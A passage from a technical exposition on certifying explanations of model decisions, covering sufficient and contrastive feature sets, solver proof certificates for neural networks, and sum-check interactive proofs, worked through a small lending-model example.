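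### Proving that no feature can be dropped

The previous section's deletion algorithm ended at {1,3}. To prove that this set has no superfluous feature, it is enough to give one counterexample for each feature in it:

- Without feature 1, only feature 3 is fixed, and the model refuses (0,1,1,0).
- Without feature 3, only feature 1 is fixed, and the model refuses (1,0,0,0).

A recipient can check both by running the model twice. In general, a set of *m* features needs *m* counterexamples and *m* runs, because it is enough to test removing one feature at a time.

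The supplier gets these counterexamples without running extra checks. The deletion algorithm keeps a feature when the check for removing it fails, and a solver normally returns the input on which the check failed. Later deletions only shrink the set of fixed features, so that input still agrees with *x* on every other feature in the final set. In the run that produced {1,3}, the two failed checks yield the two counterexamples above.

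Such a certificate proves that an explanation contains nothing unnecessary, but not that it is sufficient. For example, {2,3} is not sufficient, but it would pass the same test because (0,1,1,0) shows that neither {2} nor {3} is sufficient. A bank can therefore prove with little computation that its explanation is concise, but the more important claim, that the explanation is sufficient, still needs a coNP check.

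### Finding a smallest sufficient set from counterexamples

The duality also gives an algorithm for finding a smallest sufficient set. The algorithm keeps a list of known contrastive sets and, in each round, computes a smallest set of features that hits all of them. A checker, usually a solver, then either confirms that this set is sufficient or returns a counterexample. The features that the counterexample changes form a new contrastive set, which the algorithm adds to the list after trimming it to a minimal one if possible.

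| Round | Known contrastive sets | Proposal | Checker's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | the empty set | the model refuses (1,0,0,0) |
| 2 | {2,3} | {2} | the model refuses (0,1,1,0) |
| 3 | {2,3}, {1} | {1,2} | sufficient |

The final proposal must be a smallest sufficient set, because every sufficient set hits all the sets on the list and no set smaller than the proposal does. The deletion algorithm does not guarantee a smallest sufficient set.

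A recipient can also use the list as evidence. The sets {1} and {2,3} share no features, so any sufficient set needs at least one feature from each. Two altered inputs therefore prove that no single feature is sufficient. When the contrastive sets overlap, the recipient must also confirm that no smaller set hits all of them. Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, although modern optimization solvers can often find one.

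The loop can need exponentially many rounds. The model in the earlier example accepts an input when at least half of its 20 features are present. For an instance with all 20, the smallest sufficient sets have 10 features. A set of 9 fails because removing the other 11 features leads to a refusal. Every other set of 9 includes at least one of those 11, so this counterexample eliminates only one candidate of size 9. The proposer therefore needs 167,960 counterexamples, one for each set of 9, before it moves on to size 10. Ranking the features by weight would solve this case immediately, since the model is a perceptron.

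Contrastive sets are often much easier to collect than sufficient sets. Ignatiev and colleagues note that one minimal contrastive set can be found with a number of solver calls proportional to the logarithm of the number of features, whereas the known methods for finding a minimal sufficient set need a linear number in the worst case. For example, a binary search on the number of changed pixels would find a smallest set of pixels to change in a 784-pixel image in about ten calls, though each call is a hard problem.

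In decision trees, the two families can differ greatly in size. Suppose a tree accepts an instance. Each path to a refusal gives a contrastive set, which contains the features on that path whose values the instance doesn't share. There are no more of these sets than paths, so one can list all the minimal ones in polynomial time. But there may be a huge number of minimal sets that hit them all, and these are the minimal sufficient sets. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, describe an image of a handwritten digit whose classification by a tree has 482,185,073,664 minimal sufficient sets, some of which differ from each other on many pixels. They prove that one can still compute a tree's necessary and relevant features in polynomial time, and they suggest reporting these because one can learn little about the other sufficient sets from a single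 one.

Both families can be listed in full for some models of practical size. Ignatiev and colleagues did so for boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees, on six public datasets. On a German credit-risk dataset, each decision had on average 59 minimal sufficient sets and 67 minimal contrastive sets, and listing them took about 17 seconds. On a dataset of online loans, the averages were about two of each and a tenth of a second. The credit result matters to an applicant because a lender with 59 correct explanations can pick the most presentable one.

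### Measured gains in systems that act repeatedly

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, applied the duality to networks that choose one action after another, where each action affects the next input. An explanation is a set of features, each at a particular step, that forces the network to take the same sequence of actions. They look for contrastive sets one step at a time, work backwards to see which earlier features would also have to change, and then compute a smallest hitting set of these sets. This avoids the obvious approach of joining one copy of the network per step into a single large network and explaining that.

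They tested the method on GridWorld, where an agent moves through a grid with obstacles, and on TurtleBot, a robot navigation task. The sequences had up to 14 steps, and the time limit was three hours per step. The table compares the methods that guarantee a smallest explanation.

| System | Method | Solved | Average time when solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld | Contrastive sets, working backwards | 99.7% | 39 s |
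| GridWorld | All steps in one network | 29.8% | 405 s |
| GridWorld | Sufficient sets, step by step | 17.9% | 1,396 s |
| TurtleBot | Contrastive sets, working backwards | 96.8% | 267 s |
| TurtleBot | All steps in one network | 27.1% | 2,228 s |
| TurtleBot | Sufficient sets, step by step | 28.8% | 637 s |

The average times exclude cases that timed out, so they understate the advantage. A simpler method, which explains each step separately, took about 4 seconds on GridWorld, but it doesn't guarantee minimal explanations, and its explanations averaged 35 features instead of 7.

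These gains were obtained on very small networks. The GridWorld agents had two hidden layers of 8 units and the TurtleBot agents had two of 32, with 8 or 9 inputs per step. Part of the improvement comes from searching one step at a time, which avoids most of the computation a large joined network would require. Bassan and colleagues point out that their method is still exponential in the number of steps in the worst case. The method works well when networks are sensitive to small changes, because small contrastive sets are then easy to find.

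A complete list of contrastive sets also makes it easy to check explanations from other sources, since a supplied set is sufficient exactly when it shares at least one feature with every set on the list. Bassan and colleagues used this test on sets chosen by LIME and SHAP and found that they were often not sufficient, especially for longer sequences. With an incomplete list, the test can only show that a set is not sufficient.

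### From a possible change to a guaranteed one

A contrastive set shows only that the output *could* differ if certain features changed. For example, a higher income might turn a refusal into an approval at one value but not another, or only if the applicant's other circumstances stay the same. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, contrast this with the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis's account of "what if" statements, in which such a statement is true if its consequence holds in *all* the closest situations where its condition holds. Following that account literally would mean listing every closest altered input, and there can be exponentially or even infinitely many.

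The paper proposes a compromise with three parts: the features to change, an altered input that gives their new values, and a "support" of features that must keep their original values. Together these guarantee a different output whatever the remaining features are. For the lender's applicant, losing feature 1 alone does not guarantee a refusal, because the total would still be 3 if features 2, 3 and 4 were all present. But if feature 4 also stays absent, the total is at most 2, and the model refuses whatever features 2 and 3 are. The guarantee therefore needs feature 4 in its support, even though feature 4 was irrelevant to the acceptance.

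The new definition preserves the duality. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the minimal sets of features to change are the same as the minimal contrastive sets, so only the guarantee is new. To compute it, they find a contrastive set and then find a sufficient set for the altered input. This sufficient set must include the changed features. The guarantee is therefore a claim of sufficiency about a different input, so verifying it requires the same hard check as before. A recipient can still confirm that the altered input changes the decision by running the network once, but has to rely on a solver to check the guarantee.

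The method finished within its time limits on all 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets. It averaged 2.1 seconds for boosted trees and 0.3 seconds for small neural networks with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units. Listing all the closest altered inputs for the boosted trees hit the five-minute limit 428 times. For both kinds of model, the median number of features to change was one.

The guarantees were much narrower for the neural networks than for boosted trees. On average, 17% of the features were free to vary for the networks, compared with 58% for the trees. In 22% of cases, the guarantee for a network covered only the altered input. Choosing altered inputs that the network classified more decisively raised the average share of free features to 22% and lowered the share of guarantees covering only the altered input to 12%.

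### Whether an altered input must be realistic

If sufficiency requires an explanation to hold for every completion, the altered input disproves the bank's explanation even if no real applicant could match that input. But a recipient may care only about inputs that could occur.

Marques-Silva reports tests of Anchor, which uses sampling to find feature sets that supposedly fix the output. For boosted trees, solvers found counterexamples to 99.7% of Anchor's explanations on the German credit data and to 3.0% on the online loans data. These tests treated every combination of feature values as possible. Later work used rules inferred from the data to exclude some combinations, and its results were less negative on average.

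In some systems the rules are known exactly. In GridWorld, for example, the target never moves, so an altered sequence in which it jumps between steps is impossible. Bassan and colleagues call a contrastive set spurious if the earlier steps make its altered input unreachable, and they discard such sets. Most datasets have no such rules, so the only option is a trained detector of the kind described in the previous section.

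Unrealistic inputs can still reveal how a model works. Ignatiev and colleagues trained boosted trees to distinguish real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. Changing a single pixel near the edge of an image of a real 6 made the model classify it as computer-generated, because the model had learned to rely on stray gray pixels at the edges of some generated images. Such an image may be unlikely, but it exposes a weakness that an auditor would want to know about.

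The duality holds for any choice of permitted inputs, as long as sufficient sets and contrastive sets are defined over the same inputs. If only realistic inputs can refute an explanation, then a set is sufficient when it hits every contrastive set that has a realistic altered input, and the proof is unchanged. The supplier and the recipient therefore need to agree on the permitted inputs before they exchange explanations. Otherwise the supplier can dismiss each counterexample by claiming that its input is not permitted. It is much harder to dismiss the record of an actual applicant who shares the cited features and received the opposite decision from the same model.

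## Solver-produced proofs that a feature set is sufficient

A neural network verifier is a program that searches for an input on which a network violates a stated condition. In their work on systems that act repeatedly, Bassan and colleagues use a verifier to check sufficiency. The verifier fixes the chosen features at their values in *x*, lets the others take any permitted value, and looks for an input that the network classifies differently from *x*. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it once. If it reports that no such input exists, the set is sufficient, provided the verifier is correct.

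A verifier's report that no counterexample exists may be wrong. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) point out that verifiers are complex programs that round numbers, and that researchers have found errors in several of them. Isac and colleagues therefore modified a verifier called Marabou to produce a proof whenever it reports that no counterexample exists.

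### Splitting on hidden units and certifying each branch

A relu unit is either active, passing its input on unchanged, or inactive, outputting 0. Fixing the state of every unit would reduce the question to linear programming, as before, but Marabou tries to avoid this. It first checks whether the linear constraints alone have a solution. If they have none, the search is over. If they have a solution that also fits the relu units, it is a counterexample. Otherwise, Marabou picks a unit, splits the problem into one case for each of its states, and repeats the process on each case. The result is a tree, and there is no counterexample if every branch ends in contradictory linear constraints.

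Farkas' lemma provides a certificate for each of these endpoints, or leaves. It states that linear constraints have no solution exactly when one can multiply them by suitable numbers and add them to get a false statement, such as 0 ≤ −1. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), checking the certificate only requires confirming that no inequality has a negative multiplier, that the variables cancel, and that the constant left on the right is negative.

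The lender's original model, with weights 2, 1, 1 and 1 and threshold 3, gives a simple leaf. With {1,2} fixed, the total is 3 + *x*₃ + *x*₄, so the model would refuse only if *x*₃ + *x*₄ were below zero.

| Constraint | Where it comes from | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₃ + *x*₄ < 0 | the model refuses | 1 |
| −*x*₃ ≤ 0 | feature 3 is at least 0 | 1 |
| −*x*₄ ≤ 0 | feature 4 is at least 0 | 1 |
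| 0 < 0 | sum | |

The three multipliers are the whole certificate. The constant here is 0 rather than negative, but this is still a contradiction because the first inequality is strict. The proof covers all values between 0 and 1, so it also covers the yes/no completions. With {2,3} fixed instead, a refusal requires 2*x*₁ + *x*₄ < 1. Setting both features to 0 satisfies this, so no certificate exists and the solver returns the counterexample (0,1,1,0).

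The lender's model has no hidden units, so its proof has only one leaf. Now suppose the lender decides that features 3 and 4 together should count only once. The new network subtracts *h* = relu(*x*₃ + *x*₄ − 1) from the total, and with {1,2} fixed a refusal needs *x*₃ + *x*₄ − *h* < 0. If the solver knows only that *h* lies between 0 and 1, the linear constraints have a false solution, in which both features are 0 and *h* is 1. Splitting on the hidden unit removes it:

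- If the unit is inactive, *h* is 0 and the condition is again *x*₃ + *x*₄ < 0, which the multipliers above refute.
- If the unit is active, *h* equals *x*₃ + *x*₄ − 1. Adding this equation to the refusal condition gives 0 < −1.

Each leaf has its own multipliers, and together they show that {1,2} is still sufficient.

Verifiers also deduce tighter bounds, which avoids many splits. For example, if a ReLU unit's output is at most 5, so is its input. No combination of linear constraints yields this bound, so Isac and colleagues record it in the proof as a lemma, along with the rule that justifies it.

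The checker reads the network and the question, then goes through the tree once. It confirms that each split covers both states of a unit, that each lemma follows from a permitted rule, and that the multipliers at each leaf produce a contradiction. These checks are much simpler than the verifier's search, so the checker is easier to trust. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a checker that is itself formally verified. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) stores the multipliers as exact fractions, so rounding cannot hide a mistake in the solver's work.

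Even a perfect checker only verifies a proof about an idealized network with exact arithmetic, whereas the bank's computer rounds numbers. The checker also needs the network's weights, so a recipient who isn't allowed to see them would need a cryptographic proof instead.

### How long the proofs are

Isac and colleagues tested their method on 45 networks for preventing collisions between aircraft. The questions were about safety rather than explanations, but both kinds ask whether any input in a given range produces a forbidden output. Marabou reported no such input for 113 of the 180 questions. The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, and the multipliers at 77 of them failed the check. A more precise solver, cvc5, then proved in less than 20 seconds each that those 77 cases had no solution, which confirmed Marabou's conclusions. Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running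 time on average, and checking them was usually much faster than the original search. However, the researchers had to turn off some of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds, and the proofs didn't cover its initial simplification of the problem.

The main practical difficulty is the size of the proofs. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) shorten them by tracing each contradiction back to the lemmas it depends on and deleting the other lemmas. They also delete a lemma if the contradiction still holds without it. For example, if a leaf gives 0 ≤ −2 with the lemma and 0 ≤ −1 without it, the lemma isn't needed.

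The table gives averages for four of the six sets of questions. An entry is one list of multipliers for a leaf or a lemma.

| Network's task | Hidden units | Entries, before and after | Solving time with shortening | Checking time, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 → 8,017 | 0.6 s | 0.3 s → 0.1 s |
| Sentence classification | 128 | 55,067 → 10,119 | 15 s | 5.9 s → 1.0 s |
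| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 | 302,021 → 52,890 | 295 s | 66 s → 8 s |
| Handwritten digits | 1,750 | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,583 s | 1,633 s → 266 s |

Checking a proof can take longer than finding it. For the digit network, checking the original proofs took 1,633 seconds on average, while solving had taken 1,278. These averages include only the questions that every version of the method solved, so they leave out the hardest ones. Even with shorter proofs, 67 of the 189 questions about the digit network were unsolved after five hours. For the aircraft networks, the original method ran out of memory on 57 of 180 questions, compared with 11 for the version in the table.

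These networks are very small by current standards, and an explanation usually takes many queries. The deletion algorithm from the earlier sections makes one query per feature. But the recipient needs only the proof from the last successful deletion, which certifies the final explanation because that deletion leaves exactly the set the algorithm returns.

### Faster checks that can fail

A solver can often avoid splitting by replacing each relu unit with straight lines that bound it from above and below. In the modified lender's network, the input to the hidden unit lies between −1 and 1. The upper line on that range gives *h* ≤ (*x*₃ + *x*₄)/2. Then *x*₃ + *x*₄ − *h* is at least (*x*₃ + *x*₄)/2, which cannot be negative, so a refusal is impossible and no split is needed. The method never certifies an insufficient set, but the bounds become looser in deeper networks, and it can fail to certify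 a sufficient set.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses such bounds to free many features at once. Testing features separately would not justify this. As the previous section showed, the lender's applicant (1,1,1,0) can lose feature 2 or feature 3 without being refused, but not both. FAME instead limits the combined effect of the freed features, as in a knapsack problem. The applicant's total is 4, one above the threshold, so the freed features together may lower it by at most 1. Freeing features 1, 2, 3 and 4 could lower it by 2, 1, 1 and 0 respectively. FAME can therefore free feature 4 and either feature 2 or feature 3, which leaves {1,3} or {1,2} fixed. For a neural network, the linear bounds supply the limit and each feature's possible effect. After freeing some features, FAME recomputes the bounds over a smaller range of inputs, which often makes them tight enough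 to free more.

On a laptop-class processor, FAME took 5.6 seconds per explanation for a convolutional network that recognizes digits, when each pixel could change by up to 0.05, and its explanations had 122 pixels on average. VeriX+, an earlier method that uses Marabou for every check, took 57 seconds and returned 160 pixels. FAME's sets can still contain superfluous features. Removing them with exact checks reduced the average to 114 pixels but raised the time to 34 seconds. For one traffic-sign network, however, FAME's sets were slightly larger than those of VeriX+ (333 features against 313).

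A recipient who has the network can repeat the bound calculation for the final set, which takes little more computation than running the network once. If the set passes this test, the calculation proves that it is sufficient, and the recipient has no tree to read. This is consistent with the coNP theorem, because some sufficient sets fail the test and still need a search.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* saves time by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network outputs a range that always contains the original network's output, so a set that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If a set can't be proved sufficient for the smaller network, Bassan and colleagues undo some of the merging and try again.

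A proof that an instance's feature values contradict a different output can also supply the explanation. In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) extract from such a proof a condition that guarantees the original class. For the lender's applicant, one such condition is that the weighted total is at least 4. Unlike a list of fixed features, this condition describes how features can compensate for one another. Extracting a condition took 0.04 seconds on average for a heart-attack model with 13 features and 50 hidden units, and about 10 seconds for a digit network with 200 hidden units. But the heart-attack conditions had about 51 inequalities each, and simplifying them to about four took another 17 seconds.

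### Networks that output their own feature sets

In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) train the network to produce an explanation along with its prediction, which avoids searching for one afterwards. A second output gives each feature a score between 0 and 1, and the features that score at least 0.5 form the explanation.

During training, each input goes through the network twice. The second time, the selected features keep their values and the others change. Training minimizes the sum

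*L*(prediction) + λ·*L*(faithfulness) + ξ·*L*(size).

The first term penalizes wrong predictions. The faithfulness term penalizes the network if its second prediction differs from its first. The size term is the sum of the feature scores, which discourages the network from selecting every feature. The weights λ and ξ balance the terms, and a larger ξ gives smaller but less reliable sets.

The meaning of "sufficient" depends on how the other features change in the second pass. They can take fixed reference values or random ones, or an adversarial attack can choose them. The attack starts from a random point within the permitted range and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that most damages the prediction. The table shows results for networks trained against this attack, with changes of up to 0.12 per feature.

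| Images | Average share of features selected | Sets that held up under attack | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1.42% | 99.28% | +0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 12.99% | 90.43% | −1.96% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 0.46% | 80.88% | −4.7% |

The ImageNet network produced its explanations in about a ten-thousandth of a second. Three existing methods, applied to ordinary networks, took between two and four and a half minutes on average. Much of this work is instead done during training, which needs at least twice the usual computation, and more when it includes attacks.

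These sets have been tested but not proved sufficient. The attack found counterexamples for about 19% of the ImageNet sets, so those are definitely insufficient. Where it found none, a counterexample may still exist. The digit explanations contain about 11 pixels, far fewer than FAME's 122, but only FAME's are guaranteed to be sufficient. The two results also come from different networks, and FAME's average excludes images whose label could not change within the permitted range.

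With fixed reference values, the test settles whether a set is sufficient, but only in the weaker sense described earlier, which concerns a single completion. On IMDB film reviews, Bassan and colleagues found that the prediction stayed the same for 98.05% of the selected sets when a mask token replaced all words outside the set.

A verifier could check a set proposed by such a network with one query instead of one per feature, and a successful query would produce a certificate. The recipient could then check the proof in time proportional to its length, since the checker visits each leaf and lemma once. But the length depends on how often the solver had to split, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits can be exponential in the number of neurons. The aircraft networks have 300 hidden units and so up to 2^300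 combinations of active and inactive states. Their proofs were far shorter because most branches closed early, but this isn't guaranteed for other networks. Isac and colleagues point out that a method that always gave proofs of polynomial length would show that NP = coNP. With the certificate, the recipient doesn't have to trust the solver or repeat its search, but the prover still has to find the proof, and the recipient has to read all of it.

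## Interactive proofs of exact sufficiency

An interactive proof can spare the recipient from reading a solver's long proof, but only if the conversation has enough rounds.

### Why a short document or a few questions will not do

If every true claim of sufficiency had a written proof that a recipient could check in polynomial time, checking sufficiency would be in NP. Because checking sufficiency is coNP-complete, every other coNP problem would be in NP too, and NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Every unsatisfiable logical formula, for example, would then have a short proof of its unsatisfiability. The proofs that solvers produce for such formulas can reach hundreds of gigabytes, and in extreme cases hundreds of terabytes, according to *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2024).

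Asking questions doesn't help much if the number of rounds, each consisting of one question and one answer, is the same for inputs of every size. In 1987, Boppana, Håstad and Zachos proved that if every coNP problem had an interactive proof with a constant number of rounds, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. This hierarchy is the series of classes that starts with NP and coNP, continues with Σ₂ᵖ, and gains a level with each further alternation of "there is" and "for all". A collapse would mean that the second level already contains every problem in the hierarchy. Nobody has ruled this out, but most researchers believe that every level contains new problems.

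Protocols with a fixed number of rounds are weak because they can be reduced to one round, as Wu explains in *The sum-check protocol*. The verifier sends some random bits and the prover sends one reply, which is not very different from a written certificate. Letting the number of rounds grow very slowly is probably not enough either. Selman and Sengupta (2004) show in *Polylogarithmic-round Interactive Proofs for coNP Collapse the Exponential Hierarchy* that if a fixed power of the logarithm of the input's size were enough rounds, a similar hierarchy for exponential time would collapse.

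### Counting the bad completions

A proof becomes possible with one round per free feature. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992) prove in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* that every problem in coNP has an interactive proof. They write that researchers had generally believed the opposite. Adi Shamir then used their technique to extend the result to PSPACE.

The technique led to the sum-check protocol, which lets a prover show that the values of a polynomial add up to a stated number. To apply it to sufficiency, call a completion bad if the model's output on it differs from the output on *x*. Let *g* be a polynomial in the *k* free features that equals 1 on every bad completion and 0 on every other. The sum of *g* over all 2^*k* completions is the number of bad ones, so the set is sufficient exactly when the sum is 0.

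Both parties calculate modulo a prime *q*, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by *q*. The prime must be larger than 2^*k*, so that a nonzero count cannot look like 0. The rounds then go as follows, adapted from Katz (2011), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*:

1. The prover replaces the first free feature with an unknown *t*, adds up *g* over all values of the other free features, and sends the resulting polynomial in *t*.
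2. The verifier adds the polynomial's values at *t* = 0 and *t* = 1, and rejects if the result is not the claimed sum.
3. The verifier picks a random number *r* from 0 to *q* − 1 and sends it to the prover. The polynomial's value at *r* becomes the new claimed sum, with *r* in place of the first free feature.
4. They repeat these steps for each remaining free feature. At the end, the verifier puts all the random numbers into *g* and accepts if the result matches the last claim.

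If the set is sufficient, a prover who sends the correct polynomials passes every check.

Now suppose the lender tells the applicant (1,1,1,0) that feature 1 alone was enough. This is false, because the model refuses (1,0,0,0). The polynomial *g* = (1 − *x*₂)(1 − *x*₃)(1 − *x*₄) is 1 on that completion and 0 on the other seven, so the true sum is 1. The lender claims it is 0. Let the prime be 101.

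In the first round, the correct polynomial is 1 − *t*. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1 rather than the required 0, so sending it would expose the lender. The lender instead sends a polynomial such as 1 − 2*t*, whose values 1 and −1 add up to 0. The verifier then picks a random number, say 5. The lender's polynomial equals −9 there, which is 92 modulo 101, while the correct one equals −4, which is 97. The lender has passed the check but now has to defend another false claim, that the remaining sum is 92. The table shows one way the conversation could continue.

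| Round | Correct polynomial | Lender sends | Its values at 0 and 1 add up to | Verifier picks | Lender's new claim | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − *t* | 1 − 2*t* | 0 | 5 | 92 | 97 |
| 2 | 97 − 97*t* | 97 − *t* | 92 | 10 | 87 | 36 |
| 3 | 36 − 36*t* | 36 + 15*t* | 87 | 20 | 33 | 23 |

Finally, the verifier puts 5, 10 and 20 into *g* and gets (−4)(−9)(−19) = −684, which is 23 modulo 101. The lender's last claim was 33, so the verifier rejects the explanation without finding the counterexample (1,0,0,0).

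The lender escapes detection only if the verifier picks a number where the false and correct polynomials agree. From then on, the lender's claim is true and honest answers will pass. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so at most one of the 101 numbers helps the lender in each round. Over three rounds, the chance of escaping is at most 3/101, or about 3%. In general, the bound is the number of free features times the degree of the polynomials, divided by *q*, so a large enough prime makes it as small as desired. With *q* = 2^61 − 1, the bound in this example falls to about one in 10^18.

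The protocol is better than random sampling because the verifier can pick numbers other than 0 and 1. A verifier who picked only 0s and 1s would in effect be testing one random completion, and would be guaranteed only a one-in-eight chance of catching the lender. But two different polynomials of low degree have different values at almost every number in the full range, so a random pick almost always reveals the difference.

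The prover must not be able to predict these picks. If the lender knew that the verifier would pick 5 in the first round, it could send 79 + 44*t. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 0 modulo 101, and its value at 5 is 97, the true value. A record of the conversation doesn't prove anything to a court, since the two parties might have agreed on the picks beforehand. The usual remedy is to compute the picks from the prover's messages with a cryptographic hash function. Anyone can then check the record, but a prover with enough computing power could search for messages that produce favorable picks.

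Katz gives a version of the protocol in which the prover can start from any claimed count, not just zero. The lender could use it to prove that {1} has exactly one bad completion out of eight. If all completions are equally likely, {1} then has a precision of 7/8 with respect to the model's output.

### What the prover has to compute

The verifier checks one short polynomial per round and evaluates *g* once. The prover has far more to do, because the first polynomial sums over every combination of the other free features. This sum is easy to compute in the lender's example, where *g* is a simple product. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for neural networks in general, and the standard prover goes through all 2^*k* completions. Czerner and colleagues estimate that such a prover, even checking ten million combinations per second, could handle at most 33 variables in 20 minutes. An explanation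 that fixes 122 pixels of a 784-pixel image leaves 662 free.

A better algorithm could reduce this computing time, but probably not to polynomial time in every case. If one always ran in polynomial time, the recipient could run both sides of the conversation on one computer and find out whether a set is sufficient without help. That would give fast randomized algorithms for every problem in NP, which most researchers consider very unlikely.

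The standard prover also has to go through every completion, whereas a solver may need only seconds to show that there is no counterexample, because it rules out large groups of completions at once. Couillard, Czerner and colleagues (2023), in *Making IP = PSPACE Practical*, suggest that this inefficiency is why interactive proofs are not widely used. They designed a protocol whose prover follows the steps of a real solving algorithm based on binary decision diagrams, with a constant-factor overhead. The chance of error in their experiments was at most 10^−10.

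Later work from the same group applies this idea to logic solvers. The 2024 protocol follows the 1960s Davis-Putnam procedure. Its prover finished 79 of 108 test formulas within 20 minutes, and its verifier never took more than 0.2 milliseconds. A standard checker took up to 347 milliseconds on certificates from a modern solver, but that solver was about 100,000 times faster than the interactive prover.

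*A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) presents ResCertify, a protocol that reduces the prover's overhead to a factor of about 150 over the solver that supplies the proof. It works with any resolution proof, in which each step combines two conditions into a new one. On the larger test formulas, the verifier was about a thousand times faster than a conventional checker. The tests covered formulas with up to 250 variables and left out the part of the protocol that checks whether the prover's answers have the right mathematical form.

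ResCertify also needs two provers that do not communicate with each other, which the verifier cannot check. Czerner and colleagues therefore recommend such protocols for safety but not for security. For example, a bank could use one to protect its customers from a faulty solver, but the protocol would not protect them if the bank were dishonest and controlled both provers.

### Turning a network into a polynomial

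The lender's polynomial was easy to write down, but a network with relu units is harder because no low-degree polynomial matches relu. For 8-bit integers, relu is 0 at all 129 values from −128 to 0, and a nonzero polynomial modulo a prime has no more zeros than its degree, so the degree must be at least 129. Degrees multiply from layer to layer, so three layers would bring the degree above two million.

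*SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) avoids the problem by changing the network. It converts the weights and inputs to integers modulo a prime, and replaces relu with squaring in every layer except the last. It then uses sum-check to prove that a server ran the network correctly on given inputs. Many later systems also use sum-check for this task, according to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025). The recipient applies the last layer's function to the server's result. A proof of sufficiency must include that step, because it must establish for every completion whether the output has changed.

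Another approach keeps the original network and writes its arithmetic as a circuit of logic gates acting on single bits. Each gate then becomes a small polynomial: NOT *a* is 1 − *a*, *a* AND *b* is *ab*, and *a* OR *b* is *a* + *b* − *ab*. The degree can still double with each layer of gates. Couillard and colleagues control it by lowering every exponent to 1, which doesn't change the polynomial's value when the inputs are 0 or 1, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. Each reduction adds an exchange between the prover and the verifier. The verifier's work remains polynomial in the size of the circuit, but the circuit can be large. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes a few hundred gates, so even a network with 10,000 weights could need millions of gates.

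No published system appears to use sum-check to prove that a feature set is sufficient. The nearest is PANDA, from *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026). It proves local robustness, which means that every input within a chosen distance of *x* gets the same class. This is equivalent to the empty set being sufficient when completions must stay within that distance. Fixing some features would only narrow the set of inputs, so the same method should work for non-empty sets, although Zhong and colleagues don't test this.

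PANDA uses sum-check and related techniques to prove that the model's owner correctly calculated linear bounds on the network's output, much like those in FAME. Using these bounds instead of counting completions keeps the prover's work polynomial. For a digit network with 2.9 million parameters, producing a proof took just under four minutes and checking it took about ten seconds. However, PANDA cannot prove a true claim when the bounds are too loose. Its proofs also apply to a rounded version of the network, and they are sound only against provers who lack the computing power to break the cryptography.

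### Soundness against every prover

The sum-check protocol requires no such assumption about the prover. Lund and colleagues define soundness so that it must hold for each false claim and against every possible prover. The chance of error comes entirely from the verifier's random picks. Even if the lender has unlimited computing power and chose both the applicant and the false explanation to fool the verifier, its chance of success is at most 3/101. This bound doesn't depend on how typical the applicant is or on the model's training data.

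Systems in which the parties learn their roles, such as the Merlin-Arthur classifier, usually measure errors over a distribution of inputs instead. In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), for example, the prover and verifier are neural networks whose inputs come from a distribution. A verifier with an average error rate of 1% could still be wrong every time about one applicant.

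## Feature sets that are sufficient with high probability

Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, show that an explanation can be much shorter if it is allowed to fail occasionally. Their example is a perceptron with 1,000 yes/no features and a threshold of 1,250. The first feature has weight 1,000 and each of the others has weight 1. If an input has every feature, its smallest sufficient sets contain 251 features, the first and any 250 others. But if we fix only the first feature and toss a fair coin for each of the others, about 500 of them will be present, and the model still accepts with probability above 0.999999.

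This suggests a weaker claim. Let *z* be a random input from some distribution. A set *S* is δ-sufficient for *x* if

Pr(*f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*), given that *z* agrees with *x* on *S*) ≥ δ.

The probability on the left is the precision of *S* with respect to the model's output, not the true label. The simplest distribution is uniform filling, which makes all completions equally likely. For the lender's original model (weights 2, 1, 1 and 1, threshold 3) and the applicant (1,1,1,0), it gives these values:

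| Features held fixed | Completions accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8 of 16 | 1/2 |
| {4} | 3 of 8 | 3/8 |
| {2,3} | 3 of 4 | 3/4 |
| {1,4} | 3 of 4 | 3/4 |
| {1} | 7 of 8 | 7/8 |
| {1,2} | 4 of 4 | 1 |

The first row is the base rate, which a recipient needs to interpret the other rows. If a model accepted 95% of all inputs, the empty set would be 0.95-sufficient for every accepted applicant.

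The weaker claim is also harder to refute, because one counterexample is no longer enough. A bank that claimed only 95% can reply that the counterexample belongs to the other 5%.

### Checking the probability

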